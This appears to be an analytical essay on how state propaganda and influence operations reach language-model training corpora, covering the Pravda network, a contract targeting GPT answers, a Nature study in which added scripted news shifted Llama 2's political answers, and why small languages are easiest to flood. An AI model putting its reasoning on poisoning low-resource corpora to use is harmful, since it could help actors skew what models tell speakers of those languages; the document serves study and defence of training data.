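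The RT result is good evidence that the article, or a copy of it, was in Meta's training data. DFRLab thinks the repeated captures explain why the model memorized it so well. But RT is a Russian state broadcaster that publishes for human readers, with about 14.4 million monthly visitors by NewsGuard's figures, and nothing suggests that it wrote this January 2023 article for a language model. The completion also doesn't show how the model would answer a user who asked whether the laboratories existed, since a model can reproduce a text and still identify it as false.

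Doppelgänger is a Russian campaign best known for imitating the websites of Western newspapers. France publicly denounced it in June 2023. DFRLab concludes from the RRN result that it "has made little progress", and that models don't necessarily train on every page Common Crawl stores. The second point is true, but a failed completion doesn't prove that a model never trained on a page, especially if Common Crawl captured the page only once or twice. The 10,000 pages may have been thousands of different articles captured that rarely, whereas Common Crawl had captured the RT article at least 17 times.

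Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public-relations firms that republish state media on websites posing as independent news outlets. The sites used scripts to load the article text, probably for ordinary reasons, and this kept the articles out of the archive more reliably than a filter would have. An operator who learned of the problem could fix it, and Glassbridge's paid press releases already appear as plain text.

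The CGTN press release advertising a documentary about the Iraq War is weaker evidence about Glassbridge than it looks. DFRLab's illustration shows it on PR Newswire, a commercial service that distributes releases to many sites, so Llama could have learned the text from any of them. Llama also recalled the telephone numbers and web addresses of firms linked to Glassbridge. Press releases end with the same contact details every time, and models memorise such repeated text best.

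These examples suggest that successful propaganda got into Llama through ordinary wide distribution. DFRLab says that results vary greatly between operations, often by chance.

### Links on Wikipedia

Pravda pages could also influence a corpus indirectly if Wikipedia's editors relied on them. In 2023, VIGINUM noticed two links to the French site in an article about naval operations in the Red Sea, which somebody had added one day after another editor created the article. DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst then searched every language edition of Wikipedia for such links. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports 1,907 links on 1,672 pages in 44 languages.

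About four fifths of the links were on the Russian and Ukrainian Wikipedias. The English edition had 133, the French 28 and the German 19. Most pointed to Crimea News, the old regional portal, and many of the articles were biographies or accounts of local politics. An editor looking for the result of a regional election could easily have cited such a site without knowing who ran it.

DFRLab interprets the spread and timing of the links as a sign of strategy, but it did not identify who added them. On the Ukrainian Wikipedia, many were in articles documenting Russian military losses, a strange subject for a pro-Russian campaign to promote. People can also link to a page to discredit it. In the same study, 153 user-written notes on X posts cited the Pravda network, most of them to expose false claims.

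These Wikipedia links probably have little effect on training data. Developers who extract an article's running text usually drop the reference list, which removes the link but keeps the sentence it supports. Wikipedia also labels its outside links "nofollow", so Common Crawl's crawler ignores them. A false sentence that an editor used the link to justify could still reach the training data.

### A count in an open corpus

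The only direct count of such pages in a filtered corpus comes from *The Digital Poisoners*, a blog post by Brandizzi, a developer who works on training data. He searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024 for 306 domains listed in published investigations, and found nearly two million matching documents from 2024 alone. He also searched Nemotron, an Nvidia corpus divided by quality, and found 6,920 matches in the low-quality part and 21,998 in the high-quality part.

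These numbers almost certainly overstate the network's presence. A third of the Common Crawl matches were in Slovak, although the network targets dozens of countries, and 880,000 matches date from 2020, before the sites for Western countries existed. The likely explanation is that the list included unrelated news sites, since a major Slovak daily is called *Pravda* and a leading independent Ukrainian news site is called *Ukrainska Pravda*.

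Brandizzi's own analysis supports this. He compared the text with typical propaganda phrases and classified about 2.68% of the documents as hard propaganda. If the same share held in the high-quality part of Nemotron, about 590 of the 21,998 documents counted there would be hard propaganda.

He found fifteen times as many matches per million documents in the high-quality part as in the low-quality part, and took this as a sign that filters struggle with subtle propaganda. Filters do struggle with it, but one that favours well-written text would also favour genuine newspapers, so the difference could come from genuine articles among the matches. A researcher could settle the question by repeating the search with VIGINUM's published list of domains and reading a random sample of the matches.

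### A contract that mentions GPT

The allegations extend beyond Russia and China to Israel. US law requires firms that try to influence American opinion on behalf of a foreign government to register with the Department of Justice and disclose their contracts. In September 2025, Clock Tower X, a company run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered for work on behalf of Israel. Its $6 million contract included websites and content meant to affect how GPT models frame their answers.

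This is better evidence of intent than anything known about TigerWeb, because the parties wrote the aim down. But the contract mentions GPT only briefly, and it is unclear from the text whether the content should reach the models through training or search. Search is the more plausible route for a client who wants results soon. The filing shows only what the firm agreed to do, not whether any chatbot's answers changed.

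### Keeping the material out

A developer can exclude most of the Pravda network with one rule that blocks a single parent domain. In 2024 the operators moved most of their sites from separate domains to subdomains of that domain, which made the network easier to run. At least 137 of the 182 addresses that the American Sunlight Project listed are on it.

At least one developer has removed the Pravda network from its training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose makers also removed domains under EU sanctions and filtered Russian-language text by topic. They cited the network's 3.6 million articles and NewsGuard's one-third figure as reasons. Removing the network was sensible even though those numbers are shaky, because machine-translated copies add nothing valuable to a corpus.

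NewsGuard objects to blocking the network's domains because the operators keep adding new ones and the false stories would still be available from their original sources. Research on search results supports the second point. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages by whether they supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of propaganda domains missed most of the supporting pages, because such pages also appear on mainstream sites.

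Classifying pages by their content worked better but still produced many errors. The best language model that Tonneau and colleagues tested scored 0.73 on a measure where 1 means no missed pages and no false alarms. Smaller models tended to mistake an article about a narrative for one that endorsed it. A developer who used such a model as a filter would also remove some of the journalism that debunks the propaganda, which is the text most needed to fill a data void.

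The network's French site names the source at the bottom of every article, so a developer could also find the network's material by collecting those sources and searching the corpus for their text wherever else it appears. This would work best in the original language, since machine translation changes the wording the search has to match.

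## State media already in training corpora

The Pravda network copies much of its material from Russian state outlets, but those outlets' own websites also reach training data directly. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) counted 8.26 million English-language pages from Russian state media in FineWeb. That figure includes duplicates, but every copy had passed FineWeb's filters. The Pravda network's English-language site had only about 40,000 pages in Common Crawl, before any filtering.

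State outlets publish openly and in large volumes, and they often leave articles online for years. The fullest evidence on how this affects language models comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026). The team ran six studies, five of them about China. Only one of the six involved changing a model's training data and measuring the result. The others examined a corpus or finished models, so they can't prove that state media caused the models' answers.

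### Official wording in a Chinese corpus

The first study compared about 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, with two collections of what the researchers call state-coordinated media. One held 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

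They looked for shared sequences of five words, as FineWeb's deduplication does, but used a different measure, cosine similarity:

cos(A, B) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times sequence i appears in each document. The researchers counted two documents as a match if their similarity was 0.2 or above. Two 500-word texts in which no sequence repeats would reach that level if they shared a passage of about 104 words. Two assistants read samples of the pairs to check the threshold. Of the sampled pairs with similarities of 0.2 to 0.3, one assistant judged that 85.6% involved copying, either between the two documents or from a common source, and the other judged that 94.8% did.

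About 3.1 million (1.64%) of the Chinese documents matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Waight and colleagues found about 12 state media matches for every match to Chinese Wikipedia's text. They also note a ratio of 41 to 1, but that comparison is less fair because it counts Wikipedia pages by web address rather than by matching text.

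Only 12.2% of the 3.1 million matching documents came from a known government or news website, compared with 7.64% of all the Chinese documents. The site with the most matches, which belongs to the Communist Party's Beijing committee, supplied 4,059. The top ten also included the websites of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer. Most matching pages shared only some passages with a state article.

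The researchers see two likely explanations. Some newspapers have to print the scripts, and Common Crawl collects their pages. More often, they think, standard official phrases spread across the Chinese internet, often without any specific order to use them. The 1.64% therefore measures how widely official wording has spread, and the share of complete state articles in the corpus is probably much smaller.

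### Adding scripted news to a model's training

To test whether such text changes a model, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained separate versions on three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics and from similar dates, and ordinary CulturaX pages. They then fine-tuned every version on the same English instructions.

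The researchers asked each model 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government. When the model had been trained on 6,400 scripted articles, GPT-4o picked its answer almost 80% of the time, compared with the 50% or so expected if the extra training had made no difference. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less.

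The wording of some answers changed substantially. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 CulturaX pages answered yes, but the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. The scripted articles also shifted answers in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese.

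This result is causal, because the versions differed only in the documents the researchers added. But the experiment made it much easier for state media to influence the model than ordinary pretraining would. The scripted articles were the only new text one version received, whereas matching documents make up about one in 60 of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. The scripted articles also came at the end of pretraining, and Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* cautions that recently added documents are more likely to influence models. Finally, the researchers used LoRA, a training method that uses less compute and restricts how the weights can change.

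The experiment shows that scripted news can make a model more favourable to the government, and that it does so more than other Chinese news on similar subjects. It doesn't show how large the effect is in a commercial model. The win rate measures how often an answer was more favourable, so a slight shift counts as much as a complete reversal.

### What commercial models have memorised

The researchers couldn't inspect the training data of commercial models, so they tested what the models had memorised. They selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each phrase and counted a completion as memorised if it was nearly identical to the real ending.

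The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a share at least as high as for the general phrases. This is good evidence that official wording was in the training data, but the percentages don't measure how much state media the models remember, because the researchers chose common, distinctive phrases.

Messing, one of the paper's authors, later repeated the test on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reported much higher memorisation rates. The models again memorised state phrases at least as often as general web text. Part of the increase may come from a change in method. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the paper's companion website, the newer models could write up to 256 tokens, while the older models had a limit of 64 and received a different prompt.

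The newer models also completed more of the general phrases, so the increase is more likely due to larger models memorising more of everything than to developers adding more state media to their data. Auditors may therefore find training text in a newer model's output that an older model had learned too weakly to reproduce.

### Asking the same question in two languages

A model's answers in a language tend to draw more on training text in that language. If state media has influenced commercial models, they should therefore describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers to hide the original language. Nine research assistants then chose the more favourable answer in each pair.

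The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time when the subject was China and 52.8% of the time when it wasn't. The pattern was the same when a language model judged a wider set of answers, and the gap was larger for larger models. On questions about China, the judge chose the Chinese-language answer 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The pattern also held for 952 questions that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

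These tests establish that the language of the question affects the answer, because nothing else about the question changed, but not why it does. People writing in Chinese may describe their country more favourably for reasons unrelated to government scripts, and censorship removes some criticism that would otherwise be online. Post-training could also differ between languages.

The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in that language and in English, and compared the answers with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable than those in English. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little or tended slightly the other way.

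This result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways. The researchers also asked the models about the United States and China in the same languages. The pattern didn't appear, which ruled out the explanation that the models were more positive in general in those languages. In Messing's later test, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89 across 38 countries, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Chance is unlikely to explain such a strong correlation, but it doesn't separate the effect of scripted news from the effects of censorship or of everything else people write in a controlled media system.

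Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state influence on training data best explains all of them. I find this argument convincing for the general claim, but it is still unclear how much of the effect comes from state articles themselves.

### State media in 114 languages

Li, Haider and colleagues extended the search beyond China. They took the outlets listed in State Media Monitor, a database that rates governments' control over media organisations, and extracted every article from those outlets' websites that appears in FineWeb or its multilingual companion, FineWeb2. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

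State media here includes public broadcasters such as the BBC, which the government doesn't control editorially, as well as outlets such as Russia's RT. The database uses seven levels of control, which the researchers reduced to two, "controlled" and "independent".

Many of the articles are repeats. Keeping only the latest copy from each web address cuts the dataset from 118 million articles to 58 million, and its English part from 79 million to 21 million. FineWeb, which deduplicates each snapshot separately, therefore contains each English article almost four times on average.

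State media fell from 0.36% of pages in the English corpus in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025, but controlled outlets' share of those pages rose from 39% to 93%. Much of the rise came after late 2024, when the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute this to independent publishers opting out of crawling. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, similarly notes that state media is free to read while most major legacy outlets block AI companies' crawlers.

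The 93% figure doesn't include private newspapers, so it overstates how dependent English corpora are on controlled news. It also uses the database's 2025 ratings for every year. With the 2022 ratings, the share would still have risen from 33% to 82%.

### Why small languages are the weak point

The same amount of state publishing makes up a much larger share of the available text in a small language than in a large one. The table shows this for eight languages in FineWeb2. The number of state media pages is the total multiplied by the state media share.

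| Language | All pages | State media share | State media pages | Controlled outlets' share of state media pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 30,000 | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 20,000 | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 164,000 | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 93,000 | 0% |
| Khmer | 1.6 million | 6.8% | 108,000 | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 3.3 million | 83.3% |
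| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 7.0 million | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 1.3 million | 74.8% |

Russian has more than 200 times as many state media pages as Uyghur, but they are a far smaller share of the total. If a government added n pages to a language that already had N, its new pages would make up this share:

share = n / (N + n)

If every page passed the filters, ten thousand new pages would make up 5.7% of the Uyghur text but only 0.0014% of the Russian text.

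Developers can magnify the effect when they repeat text to help a model learn small languages. In *TildeOpen LLM*, for example, the developers repeated text in the smallest of their 34 European languages up to 2.5 times. They had about 10 million tokens of unique text in Latgalian, which is spoken in eastern Latvia. Ten thousand articles of 1,000 tokens each would have doubled that amount, and the model would have trained on each article more than twice.

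State media's share of the training data probably matters most for claims that other writers would normally contradict. Thousands of independent articles in English might dispute a government's account of a protest, while a small language may have only a few. Waight and colleagues expect influence to be strongest where an institution publishes a lot, uses consistent wording, and writes in a language that has little training data and few speakers elsewhere. A government or health agency could benefit from this without meaning to. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, the researchers found signs that public health communication influences models in much the same way.

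However, nobody has shown that the 17.8% share changes what a model says in Uyghur. The 37-country study left out languages that commercial models write poorly, and Uyghur isn't any country's national language. Some of the text in that share may also be reporting that the Chinese government would dislike. Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, has published in Uyghur, and the database now classes its parent agency as controlled.

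### Why this differs from planting

Waight and colleagues believe that the influence they found has so far been indirect and unintentional, which would mean it isn't poisoning, since poisoning requires an intent to change a model. The Chinese scripts were written for newspapers, and state broadcasters had human audiences long before chatbots existed.

An established outlet faces few of the barriers that stop someone planting content covertly. Other websites already link to it, no moderator deletes its articles, and its text has the form of news.

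Quality filters are no better at judging political claims than scientific ones. Li, Haider and colleagues give the example of Crimea, which a Russian state outlet wrote had "rejoined Russia" while a Ukrainian one wrote that Russia "annexed" it. Both versions are fluent English, so either could pass.

Deduplication would remove most copies of a script that hundreds of newspapers printed, but official phrases can survive inside otherwise different pages, as they did in CulturaX.

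### Filtering by publisher, and who decides

Developers can keep state media out of their training data by blocking its publishers. The Latvian company Tilde, which developed TildeOpen, first blocked sites using lists of banned websites, including a list from Latvia's media regulator. It then examined the remaining Russian text and still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda.

They then sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters using latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together. They removed the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which cut about 5% of the Russian documents.

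Blocking publishers would be even less effective against the text that Waight and colleagues found. Since only 12.2% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, a blocklist of all those sites would have left about 88% of them in the corpus.

Filtering by topic catches more, but it can't distinguish propaganda from opposition to it. An exiled Russian journalist's report on the war uses many of the same words as a state broadcaster's, and a gay Russian's account of his life could fall into a cluster that Tilde removed. Tilde compared its base model with others on five benchmarks of grammar, reading comprehension and knowledge, which don't show whether the filtering made the model's political answers more balanced.

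A third option is to search for the state's own text, as Waight and colleagues did, and remove only the matching passages. This would keep independent articles on the same subject, but it requires an archive of state articles in each language and would also remove official statements that journalists quote to criticise them.

All of these methods require someone to decide which sources count as propaganda. Waight and colleagues avoid the word because people can use it to attack media they oppose. Ratings also change. In 2025, State Media Monitor reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, from independent to controlled. This moved about 9.2 million English pages in WorldStateMedia into the controlled category. A developer who blocked every controlled outlet would now remove broadcasters that many people living under censorship have relied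 on for news.

Using a regulator's list makes the decision easier to defend, but developers then rely on the regulator's judgment about what to exclude. Latvia's list restricts Russian propaganda, but a government that bans opposition newspapers could give developers a list of those. Developers could at least publish their blocklists so outsiders can see what is missing and object.

Developers could also limit how much text any one publisher contributes on a subject, without excluding the publisher. This would suit small languages better than a complete ban. Excluding all state media would remove 7.7% of Norwegian Nynorsk pages, all from an independent public broadcaster.
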